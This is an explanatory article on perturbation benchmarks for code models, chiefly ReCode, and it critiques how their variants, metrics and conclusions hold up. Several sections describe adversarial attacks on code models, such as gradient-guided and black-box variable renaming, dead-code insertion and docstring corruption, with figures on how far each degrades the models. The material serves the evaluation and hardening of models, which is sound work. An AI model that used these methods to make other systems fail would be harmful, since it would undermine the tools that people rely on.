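# Robustness benchmarks for code models: how ReCode-style perturbation suites work, and where they fail or disagree

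## What a perturbation benchmark for code models tests

A perturbation benchmark for code models measures whether a language model that writes or reads programs still succeeds when the same task is presented slightly differently. Its builders take a coding task with a known way of checking answers and change the wording of the request, or the accompanying code, in a way meant to keep the task the same. They then compare the model's success on the original (the nominal prompt) with its success on the changed versions (the variants). ReCode, which a team mostly at Amazon published in 2022, set the pattern for models that generate code.

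*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) opens with two failures. In one, InCoder-6B, a public code model, had to complete a Python function called `test_distinct`. The docstring, a plain-language description inside the function, read "determine whether all the numbers are different from each other are not" (the garbled ending is in the original task). InCoder correctly used `==` to compare the number of distinct values with the length of the list. The researchers then machine-translated the sentence into another language and back, which turned it into a request, in better English, to see if all numbers differ from each other. InCoder now wrote the same line with `!=`, which reverses the result, even though the docstring still contained an example call showing that the list 1, 5, 7, 9 should give `True`.

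The other failure came from a larger model, CodeGen-16B-mono, on a function named `remove_lowercase`. The model solved the original problem by keeping only the uppercase letters. When the name changed to camel case, `removeLowercase`, the model returned the whole string converted to lowercase.

These examples are hand-picked. A benchmark is supposed to measure how often such failures occur, which requires an agreed way to decide that an answer is wrong and some assurance that the perturbation didn't change the task.

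### Prompts, tests and pass@k

A prompt for code generation can contain a description of what the function should do, its signature (name and arguments), helper functions and sometimes a half-written body. The model then writes the rest of the function.

ReCode takes its tasks from two older benchmarks. One is HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote its 164 problems by hand because models train on much of GitHub, which already holds solutions to many published exercises. Each prompt consists of a header, a signature and a docstring. The model writes the function body, and a program runs the result against unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. An answer counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

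MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is larger and rougher. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues collected 974 tasks from crowdworkers at Google who knew basic Python. Each task has a short problem statement, a solution and three test cases. The median solution is five lines long. Some statements were ambiguous, such as a request for "the number of squares in a rectangle", so the team checked and edited a subset by hand. The paper reports 426 tasks in that subset, but Hugging Face's card for the public copy, *Mostly Basic Python Problems*, lists 427.

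On 100 tasks that appear in both versions, the editing raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 79%. Because the edits removed real ambiguity and also repaired signatures and tests, this isn't a perturbation result. But it does suggest that the nominal prompt is not a neutral baseline, since it is only one of many possible wordings and in MBPP is sometimes a poor one.

Tests can also accept incorrect code, and any robustness score based on them then counts that code as correct. CodeGen's `remove_lowercase`, which was counted as correct, keeps only uppercase letters, so it would also delete digits and spaces. None of the example calls in the prompt contains a digit or a space.

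The usual summary of test results is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated solutions passes. Generating exactly k solutions and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n for each task (200 in their experiments), count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random handful of k would contain at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

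The fraction is the chance that all k picks are wrong. Suppose a model writes five solutions to a task and two of them pass. For k = 1, the task scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the task scores 0.7. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.4)², which gives 0.64, is biased. If none of the model's solutions to a second task pass, that task scores 0, and pass@2 averaged over the two tasks is 0.35.

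Pass@k depends heavily on k. Codex, which Chen and colleagues introduced with HumanEval, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. ReCode's main results use one answer per prompt, which the model generates by always choosing the most probable next token. Pass@1 is then the share of tasks solved.

### Where the change goes

A benchmark can perturb the wording of the task with typos, synonyms or a full paraphrase. No program can confirm that two English sentences describe the same function, so a person has to judge whether the new wording keeps the original meaning.

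A benchmark can instead perturb the code in the prompt. This code may be the first half of a reference solution that the model has to finish, or a whole program that it has to explain or repair. Typical changes rename a variable, turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop or insert a branch that never runs. These changes can be checked more reliably, at least for complete programs, by running the original and changed versions on the same tests and comparing the outcomes, which software engineers call differential testing.

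Function names are part of both the code and the task description. Renaming a function doesn't change how the program runs, as long as the tests call the new name. But a name like `remove_lowercase` describes the task to a model about as clearly as the docstring does. One of ReCode's variants changes `find_char_long` to `discover_char_long`, and it seems fairer to call that a rewording than a change to the code.

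The largest thing a benchmark can perturb is a whole repository, with its files, imports and tests. *SoK*, a survey of security in AI for code (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), points to SWE-bench, in which models must resolve real GitHub issues, as one of the more realistic evaluations in a field that still mostly tests short Python snippets. Renaming something in a repository requires changing every file that uses it. An agent working in a repository can also search the code, run it and try again, so it may recover from a confusion that would make a single attempt fail.

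### Renaming attacks before ReCode

Earlier robustness research mostly attacked models that label existing code. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked code2vec, which reads a Java method and predicts its name. Given a sorting routine, code2vec predicted `sort` with 98.54% probability. After the researchers renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted `contains` with 99.97%. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights and reduce its error. To find `ttypes`, the researchers held the weights fixed and used the gradient to estimate how a different variable name would change the error. They tried the name the gradient favoured most and repeated the step if the prediction hadn't changed. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, extended the method to eight kinds of change, including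 dead code, print statements and `try`/`catch` wrappers, and to sequences of changes.

A gradient-based attack is white-box, meaning that it needs access to the model's internals. A black-box attack uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), a black-box attack from 2020, proposes random replacement names and uses the model's predicted label and confidence to decide which to keep. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) objected to the names MHM found, such as `qmp_async_cmd_handler` as a replacement for `buffer`. Their attack, ALERT, gets candidate names from a language model that is given the surrounding code, and in the same function it chose `queue`. Human judges rated ALERT's variants 3.95 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 2.18 for MHM's. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code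 Models* (2026) presents *Strike*, an attack that combines structural changes with renaming and still ranks candidate names by similarity to keep them plausible.

### Why tests made generation measurable

Scoring an attack on a classifier is easy, because the attack succeeds if the predicted label was right before the change and wrong after it. Testing is possible even without knowing the right label. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 papers, describes the usual procedure as counting any difference between the predictions for the original and transformed programs as a failure. This is metamorphic testing, and it avoids the oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing the correct output for every new input.

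Checking whether the output stays the same doesn't work for a model that generates text or code, because changing the prompt usually changes the output, and the new output may be just as good. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) applied renaming attacks to models that write code comments, but a comment has no test suite, and two good comments on the same function may share few words. Comparing the text of generated code with a reference solution has the same weakness. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's answers with BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping wording, incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

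Running the code removes most of this difficulty. As Wang and colleagues point out, robustness research on language had concentrated on classification because judging generated text is so subjective, whereas a generated program either passes its tests or doesn't. The nominal prompt's tests can also judge every variant, since each variant is supposed to ask for the same function. The model can use a loop for one variant and a list comprehension for the next without penalty. The paper on DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, had already included a brief robustness study in 2022, but Wang and colleagues considered its perturbations too narrow and its massive number of samples unrealistic. Robustness testing of generation was slow to catch on elsewhere. In 2025, Asgari and colleagues still listed generation among the tasks to which metamorphic testing should expand.

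The benchmark assumes that each variant still asks for the same program as the original prompt. If a paraphrase changes the task, a model that follows it faithfully fails the original tests, and the benchmark counts this as a lack of robustness. Executable tests check whether the program does what the original task required, but not whether the variant still requires it.

### Random variants and guided search

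The renaming attacks all use the model's response or gradient after each change to choose the next one. ReCode instead draws its variants at random within the rules of each transformation, before any model is run on them.

Wang and colleagues left out guided search because it is hard to keep the results natural and because search often takes more computation. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) supports both reasons. It found that existing attacks involve trade-offs between effectiveness and both efficiency and naturalness. ALERT, which produced more natural identifier names, succeeded only 20.32% of the time on average across three tasks.

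Testing every model on the same perturbed prompts also makes their results easier to compare. An adversarial search tailors its variants to the model under attack, and Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their variants carried over from one model to another. Wang and colleagues were able to release a single set of perturbed HumanEval and MBPP prompts for everyone to use.

Random sampling gives only a lower bound on the harm a search could find. If a model fails on one of five randomly drawn variants of a task, a thorough search of all the variants the rules allow would also find a failure. But a model can pass all five and still fail on other variants. If 1% of the allowed variants break it, five random draws will miss all of them about 95% of the time. The bound assumes that the search follows the same rules as the sampler, that the variants preserve the task, and that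 the model's failures come from the changes rather than from randomness in how it generates its output.

Two studies measured how loose the bound is. Yefet and colleagues gave random renaming and gradient-guided renaming the same number of attempts on code2vec. The model kept 34.10% of its originally correct predictions under random renaming and 6.00% under guided renaming. Ramakrishnan and colleagues made a similar comparison for each transformation separately. The figures below are for code2seq, another model that predicts method names, which had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 41.4 before any transformation.

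| Change to the program | F1 points lost, random choice | F1 points lost, gradient-guided choice |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a print statement | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Wrap the body in `try`/`catch` | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Unroll a `while` loop | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A reader who saw only the random column would conclude that renaming hardly matters to this model. The last row is the opposite case, because unrolling a loop involves no choice of name or string and so leaves nothing to search over. Some of ReCode's transformations also have only one possible result. A function name, for example, has one camel-case spelling, so a single test is enough. The bound is loosest for transformations with the most possible results, such as typos or new variable names. These ratios come from small models that predict names, though, and neither study shows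 that the gap is as wide for large models that write whole programs.

The field's terminology obscures the difference between testing a model on random variants and searching for variants that break it. Asgari and colleagues note that researchers describe much the same tests as adversarial attacks, counterfactual examples or obfuscation, and they argue that how the changes are applied matters as much as which changes are made. A suite that draws its variants at random may well be called adversarial, but a high score on it means only that the model withstood the variants that were sampled, since nobody searched for ones that would break it.

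## How ReCode builds its perturbed prompts and what it found

ReCode changes four parts of a prompt: the docstring, the function name, the syntax of the code supplied with the task, and the layout of that code. Wang and colleagues wanted changes that programmers make in practice and that don't alter the task. They took many of them from existing tools for altering text and code, then restricted how those tools could alter a programming task.

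### Docstrings

The ten docstring transformations come from NL-Augmenter, a library for enlarging text datasets and testing robustness. ReCode extracts the sentences from the docstring, applies one transformation to them and puts the result back in the prompt.

Without restrictions, the library garbles references to code. In Wang and colleagues' example, "Create a list a[][]" could become "Create a list [a][]". To prevent this, they run tree-sitter, a parser that breaks source code into its grammatical parts, on the prompt and the reference solution together. It finds the names of functions, variables and types, and the transformations skip those words in the docstring.

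All other words can change. The table shows the settings and fragments of what each transformation did to an MBPP task that asks for all words of at least four characters in a string. "Fixed" means that a given sentence has only one possible result.

| Transformation | Setting | Fragment of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Typos (ButterFingers) | 5% chance per character | "ar leasy 4 characters" |
| Swapped neighbouring letters | 5% chance per pair | "rWite a function" |
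| Random capitals | 35% chance per character | "WriTe a fUnctiOn" |
| Stray or missing spaces | 10% for adding, 5% for removing | "w hichare" |
| Synonym inserted after a word | 35% chance per word | "find discover all words" |
| Synonym in place of a word | 35% chance per word | "in a chain" |
| Different inflection | random words, same part of speech | "Writes a functions to found" |
| Past tense | fixed | "which was at least" |
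| Future tense | fixed | "which will be at least" |
| Translation to German and back | fixed | "words in a string at least 4 characters long" |

Wang and colleagues kept the typo rates low so that the prompts would look natural. Protected names block many of the synonym substitutions, so fewer words change than the 35% rate suggests. Capitalization has no comparable limit, so a sentence of 60 lower-case letters gets about 21 capitals. Most of the team's annotators judged that setting possible in practice but rare.

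Synonym insertion can also produce text that people are unlikely to type. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) reuses ReCode's docstring changes and sorts them by whether they act on characters, words or whole statements. In one of its examples, "generate" became "generate beget".

### Function names

Six transformations change the name of the function the model has to write. One switches between naming conventions, so `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong`. The other five split the name into words and apply the docstring methods to them at the same 5% and 35% rates. They produce `finf_char_long` (a typo), `find_cahr_long` (swapped letters), `finD_chaR_long` (capitals), `found_chars_long` (inflection) and `discover_char_long` (a synonym).

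ReCode changes the function's name everywhere in the prompt, including the example calls in the docstring, so a header with `findCharLong` is never followed by examples that call `find_char_long`.

### Code in the prompt

HumanEval and MBPP prompts contain little code to rewrite, so Wang and colleagues made a second version of each dataset that adds partial code, the first half of the reference solution, to each prompt. If the solution has seven lines, the prompt includes the first three, and the model has to write the rest.

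Given half a solution along with the description, CodeGen-16B-mono, the largest model in the study, solved 54.9% of HumanEval, compared with 30.5% from the description alone. ReCode uses the higher figure as the baseline for measuring the effect of code changes.

Three of the six syntax transformations rewrite loops, branches or comparisons. ReCode takes them from NatGen, an earlier project on pre-training code models:

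- Dead-code insertion adds a loop that runs zero times or an `if` whose condition is always false, at a random place. ReCode fills the block with a statement copied from the code nearby.
- The for/while switch rewrites one loop as the other kind.
- Operand swap turns a comparison around, so that `a<b` becomes `b>a`.

The other three rename the variable that occurs most often in the partial code. One gets the new name from CodeBERT, a language model trained on code. It masks every occurrence of the variable, collects CodeBERT's suggestions for each gap and picks the name with the highest total score. Another, which also comes from NatGen, always uses `VAR_0`. The last uses a made-up string of letters and digits.

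The six format transformations don't change the program's structure. Three of them insert blank lines, one at random positions, one between the docstring and the code, and one at the end of the prompt. The other three replace indentation spaces with tabs, split the longest line in two, and turn the docstring into comment lines.

The counts of ten, six, six and six transformations add up to 28, but Wang and colleagues write "over 30" in the paper and on the project's page at Amazon. Yang, a co-author of ReCode, gives the same figure in the dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026). *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025), which extends the suite to other programming languages, counts 28. *CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of ReCode's authors, lists a second kind of dead-code insertion, which would make 29. The difference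 hardly affects the results, but anyone reproducing the suite should name the transformations they ran instead of relying on the count.

The code that Wang and colleagues released first creates the variants, then generates and tests the answers, and finally summarises the results. Users can skip the first step by loading the released variants. Hugging Face hosts a copy of the HumanEval variants, with one subset for each group of transformations. The subset of syntax changes is called `natgen`, after the project that supplied four of its six transformations.

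### One task in several versions

The MBPP task `remove_Occ` asks for a function "to remove first and last occurrence of a given character from the string". One of its three examples turns "hello" into "heo" by removing both occurrences of the letter l. With partial code, the prompt looks like this:

```python
def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    """..."""                        # the request and three examples
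    for i in range(len(s)):          # first half of the solution
        if s[i] == ch:
            s = s[0:i] + s[i + 1:]   # cuts out the first match
            break
```

The model still has to write the part that removes the last occurrence.

Wang and colleagues print only the code variants of this task, but their rules are easy to apply by hand to produce the others. At a rate of 5%, typos might change the request to read "first and lasr occurrence of a given charactee from the strimg". Changing the naming convention turns the function name into `removeOcc` in the header and all three examples. Both changes start from the original prompt, without the partial code.

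The for/while switch, a syntax change, replaces the `for` line with `i = 0` and `while i < len(s):`, and adds `i = i + 1` at the end of the loop. Renaming with CodeBERT changes `s` to `lines` throughout, while the random scheme changes it to `z5`. Dead-code insertion puts `if False: break` before the loop. In this published example, the `break` is outside any loop, which current versions of Python reject as a syntax error even in a branch that never runs, so no completion of the prompt could pass under those versions.

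A format change can be as small as one blank line after `break`. Converting the docstring to comments is more visible, because it removes the triple quotation marks and starts every line of the request and the examples with `#`.

These variants don't all have the same correct continuation. Zhang and colleagues call a change context-free if the original second half of the solution would still work after it. A typo in the docstring or an added blank line is context-free. Renaming `s` to `lines` is context-sensitive, because the rest of the function must then use `lines` too. A model that carries on with `s` refers to a variable that no longer exists, so it rightly fails the tests. Robustness in ReCode therefore means that the answer stays correct, even if its text has to change.

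### The experiment

Wang and colleagues tested nine public models from 2021 and 2022. Six were CodeGen models with 2, 6 or 16 billion parameters, each size in a Python ("mono") and a multi-language ("multi") version. The other three were InCoder with 1 and 6 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. The results therefore apply to an early generation of models, all far weaker than the code models of 2026.

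Each model generated one answer per prompt by greedy decoding. Random transformations produced five versions of each task, and fixed ones produced one. A task counted as robustly solved in a category only if the model solved every version from every transformation in that category. Robust Pass is the share of tasks that meet this condition, and Robust Drop is the percentage by which Robust Pass is lower than the score on nominal prompts. For example, CodeGen-16B-mono solved 90 of the 164 HumanEval tasks with unchanged partial code and 26 under all the syntax changes, a Robust Drop of 71.11%.

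The averages over the nine models were:

| Category | Robust Drop, HumanEval | Robust Drop, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 60.67% | 75.31% |
| Function name | 41.61% | 46.59% |
| Code syntax | 72.58% | 93.40% |
| Code format | 43.30% | 45.73% |

These drops are large, but a model loses a task if it fails any one of the perturbed versions, so they don't mean that a typical perturbation breaks a model 60% or 90% of the time. The number of versions also differs between categories. Going by which transformations the paper describes as deterministic, a model has to solve 38 docstring variants of each task, 26 function-name variants, up to 26 syntax variants and only 10 format variants. A category with more random transformations gives a model more chances to fail, so the table alone can't show that rewording is harder to handle than reformatting.

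ReCode's use of five random versions per perturbation was a compromise. When Wang and colleagues varied the number from one to ten for CodeGen-16B-mono, the performance drops kept growing but gradually levelled off, most noticeably for docstring and syntax changes, which have the most possible results. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of versions, and five already produces roughly a hundred variants of every task.

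Results for single transformations are easier to interpret. For CodeGen-16B-mono on HumanEval, the docstring category as a whole had a Robust Drop of 58%. The drop was 42% for random capitals, 42% for stray spaces, 38% for typos, 34% for synonym substitution and 20% for translation to German and back. Changing to the past tense caused no drop, and changing to the future tense very slightly improved the score. For this model, corrupted characters lowered the score more than a fluent paraphrase did, although typos had more chances to cause a failure because they were tested in five versions and the paraphrase in only one.

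### Dead code and the syntax result

Wang and colleagues concluded that code models are most sensitive to syntax changes, which they took as evidence of a significant weakness in the models' understanding of syntax. Their results for the single transformations support something narrower. These are the Robust Drops for CodeGen-16B-mono:

| Syntax change | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Dead-code insertion | 71.11% | 90.29% |
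| For/while switch | 2.22% | 6.83% |
| Operand swap | 6.67% | 4.68% |
| Renaming with CodeBERT | 5.56% | 10.43% |
| Renaming to `VAR_0` | 10.00% | 10.07% |
| Renaming to a random string | 14.44% | 25.36% |
| All six together | 71.11% | 93.34% |

On HumanEval, dead code accounts for the whole drop. If the model still solved a task with dead code in the prompt, it also solved it under the other five changes. The same is true of six of the nine models. The model has trouble with useless code in the middle of an unfinished function, but it handles a rewritten loop 98% of the time, so it doesn't seem to have a general problem with syntax.

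One of the failures in the paper's appendix shows what can happen. The HumanEval task `change_base` converts a number to another base and returns it as a string. Its partial code ends with the opening line of a `while` loop, and CodeGen-16B-mono originally went on to write the loop's body and the final `return ret`. The perturbed prompt ended like this:

```python
    ret = ""
    while x > 0:
        for _i_3 in range(0):   # inserted, runs zero times
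            return ret
```

The model added an empty line and stopped. Nothing in the loop changes `x`, so the function never finishes for any positive number. Wang and colleagues suggest that the inserted `return` may have misled the model, and they note that dead code is especially harmful when the model has to continue directly after it.

Zhang and colleagues describe a similar failure on `test_distinct`, the task that checks whether all the numbers in a list differ. The partial code tests for this, and the inserted lines `if False:` and `return True` come right after the test. A 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model added only `return False`, so the function can never return `True`.

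In both cases, the correct answer still needs the inserted statement. ReCode copies the contents of its dead blocks from neighbouring code, so a dead block can look like the next step of the solution, already written. This seems a likelier explanation for the two failures than an inability to parse the code, though two hand-picked examples aren't enough to confirm it. Programmers would also rarely leave such a block directly above the cursor, so the largest drop in the benchmark comes from one of its less ordinary changes.

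Zhang and colleagues ran ReCode on two public 2023 models outside the original nine, StarCoder and WizardCoder, using HumanEval and MBPP together. Syntax perturbations again caused the largest Robust Drops, 92.91% for StarCoder and 83.86% for WizardCoder. StarCoder solved slightly more of the nominal prompts than CodeGen-16B but fewer under format changes (23.61% against 39.59%).

### Blank lines and typos

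The appendix also shows a failure caused by one blank line at the end of the prompt. The task `sum_squares` squares the numbers at some positions in a list, cubes those at others, leaves the rest unchanged and adds everything up. Given the code for the squares, CodeGen-16B-mono correctly added one branch for the cubes and another for the unchanged numbers. With the blank line added to the prompt, it wrote the branch for the cubes but omitted the one for the unchanged numbers, so the function returns 1 instead of 6 for the list 1, 2, 3.

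This striking example is not typical. With a blank line added at the end, CodeGen-16B-mono solved 88 HumanEval tasks, a net loss of two from 90. On MBPP, the Robust Drop was 8.09% for that model and 29.17% for its 6-billion-parameter version. Inserting blank lines at random positions, with five versions of each task, produced a drop of about 17% for the larger model on both datasets.

The third failure in the appendix comes from typos. In the task `truncate_number`, the model must return the decimal part of a number, and the perturbed docstring contained the words "Retuxn the decimal pert". With the original prompt, CodeGen-16B-mono subtracted the whole part from the number. With the typos, it also added the whole part back, which returns the number unchanged, even though the prompt still contained an example in which 3.5 gives 0.5.

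### Model size, training data and dataset

Within a model family, larger models generally solved more tasks under perturbation. Wang and colleagues report that the average Robust Pass of the CodeGen-mono models rose from 0.174 at 2 billion parameters to 0.217 at 16 billion. But Robust Relative, the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction, also rose, from 27.90% to 35.91%. They took this increase as a sign that larger models may be overfitting.

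Averaged over the eight category results (four for each dataset), Robust Drop is about 50% for the 2-billion-parameter model, 57% for the 6-billion one and 51% for the largest. The largest model solved more tasks to begin with and lost about the same proportion of them as the smallest. Robust Relative can rise simply because a model solves more tasks, since it counts changes as a share of all tasks and a model that solves very few has few to lose. The figures therefore give little reason to suspect overfitting or to think that size made these models proportionally less fragile.

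The comparison between model families has a similar problem. At 6 billion parameters, both CodeGen models had a higher Robust Pass than InCoder and GPT-J in every category. Wang and colleagues think more diverse training data may be why. They add that CodeGen does worse on the two relative measures and may have learned to use spurious features of the data. In their own MBPP results, however, both CodeGen models did better than InCoder and GPT-J on Robust Drop, one of those relative measures, in all four categories. On HumanEval, the order varies by category.

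ReCode's last main conclusion is that MBPP is the harder test of robustness because its code varies more in style. Some of its solutions, for example, indent by a single space. The average drops are larger on MBPP in every category, but if code style were the main cause, the format category should show a wide gap between the benchmarks. Instead, its gap is the narrowest, at 2.43 percentage points, compared with 14.64 for docstrings and 20.82 for syntax. MBPP's rough problem statements might explain part of the docstring gap, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of code style.

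Some of ReCode's perturbed prompts were evidently easier for InCoder-6B and GPT-J than the originals, and unusual formatting in the originals may be part of the reason. InCoder-6B solved 29.2% of the MBPP tasks with the original partial code and 32.5% after ReCode changed the indentation. GPT-J's score rose from 17.6% to 21.1% under operand swap, even though a task counted as solved only if the model solved every random version.

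### Limits and a follow-up

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ReCode covers only Python functions from two datasets and can't represent the many other ways people use code completion. They expect the transformations to carry over to other languages. They leave separating the effects of training data and model architecture to later work. Their evidence that the variants keep their meaning comes from human ratings and text-similarity scores, not from a check of every prompt.

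The ReCode paper also notes as a limitation that the benchmark measures fragility without reducing it, and suggests training on perturbed code. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ReCode's own transformations. They fine-tuned CodeGen models on public source code in which a quarter of the examples contained up to two perturbations. To keep the models from learning to write typos and dead code themselves, they excluded those tokens from the training objective.

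With ten random dead-code versions of each task, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ordinary code solved 3.32% of the tasks. After training on perturbed code it solved 41.16%, while its score on the nominal partial-code prompts fell only from 54.46% to 53.16%. Robustness to random variable names didn't improve (37.07% before, 36.03% after). The weakness behind ReCode's largest drop was therefore easy to train away, at least for the kind of dead code ReCode generates. The same program produced the training examples and the test variants, so the model may partly have learned to recognise that program's patterns, such as loops over `range(0)`. The experiment doesn't show how the model would handle useless code left by a person.

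## Rewording a task and checking that it still asks for the same program

For a model's failure on a reworded prompt to count as fragility, the prompt must still ask for the same program, and it should be something a programmer might plausibly write. A change in meaning makes the score wrong, while unnatural wording alone leaves it correct but only for a situation that rarely comes up.

For a benchmark that scores answers with tests, the first requirement means exactly that every program that does what the variant asks should pass the original tests. A variant can add a demand, such as leaving the input list unmodified, and still meet this requirement, because programs that satisfy the extra demand still pass. But if a variant drops a condition or permits a second reading, a model can do what the prompt asks and fail.

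A reworded task can look strange and still ask for the same program, as with "WriTe a fUnctiOn" from one of ReCode's variants. It can also read naturally after its meaning has changed. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) used GPT-4 to make task descriptions ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Experts rated 85% of the results natural, and 93% contained the intended defect. A high naturalness rating is therefore no evidence that the meaning has survived, since a description can leave out an edge case and still read well.

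### Asking people to compare prompts

Wang and colleagues had people rate meaning preservation and naturalness separately. They recruited software engineers online, screened them with a Python interview and ran practice rounds before the real ratings. Five annotators rated each item. To judge meaning, annotators compared 150 pairs of original and perturbed prompts (100 from MBPP, 50 from HumanEval) and scored each pair 1 if the meaning was "exactly preserved", 0.5 if it was slightly changed and 0 if it was totally changed. To judge naturalness, they rated 300 single prompts in shuffled order, half of them unperturbed, and scored each 1 if it was natural, 0.5 if it was possible in practice but rare and 0 if it was not natural.

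| Average rating | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Naturalness, original prompts | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Naturalness, perturbed prompts | 0.75 | 0.80 |

At least three of the five annotators chose "exactly preserved" on 90% of the pairs, which was all but about 15. Typos, random capitals and swapped letters caused most of the loss of naturalness.

The annotators often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters beyond chance, was 0.52 for meaning and 0.36 for naturalness, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Wang and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but 0.36 is only "fair" on the usual scale. Kappa for meaning was lower on MBPP (0.46) than on HumanEval (0.66), perhaps because MBPP's requests are vaguer, which makes it harder to tell whether their meaning has changed.

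The average ratings could hide one harmful transformation among harmless ones, such as adding blank lines. The paper gives no separate rate for each transformation, and if the 150 pairs covered all of ReCode's transformations evenly, each accounted for only about five pairs.

A subtler weakness is that reviewers compare the two versions side by side. Someone who has just read the original knows what the damaged version is supposed to mean, but the model is given only the damaged version.

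A later manual check broadly supports ReCode. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* combined ReCode's transformations with six from OpenAttack, a toolkit for attacking language models, to produce 38,692 variants. The researchers calculated that they needed to inspect 381. ReCode's changes generally kept the meaning, while OpenAttack's more aggressive ones risked changing it. A sample of that size is enough to judge the collection as a whole, but it averages only about 11 variants per method.

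### Measuring the distance between sentences

Human ratings are slow, so Wang and colleagues also scored the rewordings automatically. A sentence-embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, a vector, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then serves as a similarity score:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

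A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they have little similarity. The average was 0.93 for perturbed docstrings and 0.81 for perturbed function names. Wang and colleagues took these scores as evidence that the variants were of good quality.

One of their own examples shows that a score can be low even when the meaning hasn't changed. The name `interperse` (HumanEval's `intersperse`, misspelt in the paper) scored only 0.21 against `intErpErse`, which differs only in capitalization. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a surrounding sentence, but the way they prepared the names may matter more. The embedding model is apparently insensitive to case, since docstrings with random capitals scored a perfect 1.00. But the researchers split each function name into words before scoring it, and a program that splits at capitals would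 turn `intErpErse` into "int Erp Erse". The name `has_ClosE_Elements`, which has underscores to mark the word boundaries, scored 1.0 against the original.

High scores aren't reliable either. On MBPP, docstrings with swapped letters averaged 0.87 and those with substituted synonyms averaged 0.84. The averages differ by only 0.03, even though a swapped letter almost never changes a task and a bad synonym easily can. Embedding models also tend to place sentences close together when they share a topic and most of their words, such as requests for the "largest" and the "smallest" element.

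*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) uses embeddings differently, to rank paraphrases by their cosine distance from the original prompt. A language model called BART writes five paraphrases of each coding prompt. In one example, StarCoder2 passed the tests with the original prompt and a close paraphrase but failed with a distant one. However, distant paraphrases are also the most likely to have changed the task. If scores fall as distance increases, the cause could be the model's dependence on familiar wording, a growing number of invalid prompts, or both.

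### Asking programmers which changes happen

ReCode's designers chose transformations that they considered natural and collected ratings afterwards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLPerturbator*, asked programmers first. (This is Junkai Chen, not the Chen of the HumanEval paper.)

They drew up 25 categories of change from 43 papers and their own experience, then surveyed practitioners through contacts at companies including Microsoft, Ericsson and Huawei. After they removed five people who had never used a language model to write code, 52 valid responses remained. Participants saw one example of each category and said whether it could occur in practice.

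Chen and colleagues kept the 18 categories that got a "yes" from at least half of the participants. The seven they dropped included synonym insertion ("find discover") and three ways of scrambling the letters of a word. Most of the programmers surveyed didn't believe that anyone inserts synonyms like that, but it is one of ReCode's ten docstring transformations, and it lowered CodeGen-16B-mono's HumanEval score by 26% in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

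The survey also produced three combinations, which pair a keyboard typo with an extra space, a doubled letter or a missing letter. Participants' comments shaped the rules too. For example, one participant remarked that people repeat short words, as in "to to", so the program repeats only words of up to three letters.

The program then applied all 21 changes to HumanEval's 164 tasks and the 427 hand-checked tasks of MBPP, producing about 12,400 prompts. Two of the researchers checked whether each change belonged to the intended category and affected only the description, and whether the resulting prompt looked natural. They rewrote by hand any prompt that failed either check. They released the repaired sets as HumanEval-R and MBPP-R.

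On average, 86.6% of the HumanEval variants and 91.8% of the MBPP variants looked natural before repair. The categories differed widely, and the survey was a poor guide to which ones would work:

| Change | Survey participants who called it realistic | Natural results, HumanEval | Natural results, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute a synonym | 96.2% | 21.3% | 41.2% |
| Repeat a short word | 50.0% | 92.1% | 99.5% |
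| Swap neighbouring words | 50.0% | 68.3% | 76.4% |

The participants judged the idea of replacing words with synonyms, and their example changed "find" to "locate". The program takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense, but it doesn't check which sense a sentence uses. In one prompt about odd numbers, it replaced "odd" with "queer". Programmers also vary their wording, but they choose words that fit the meaning. After the repairs, the HumanEval results for this category largely reflect how models handle synonyms that two researchers chose.

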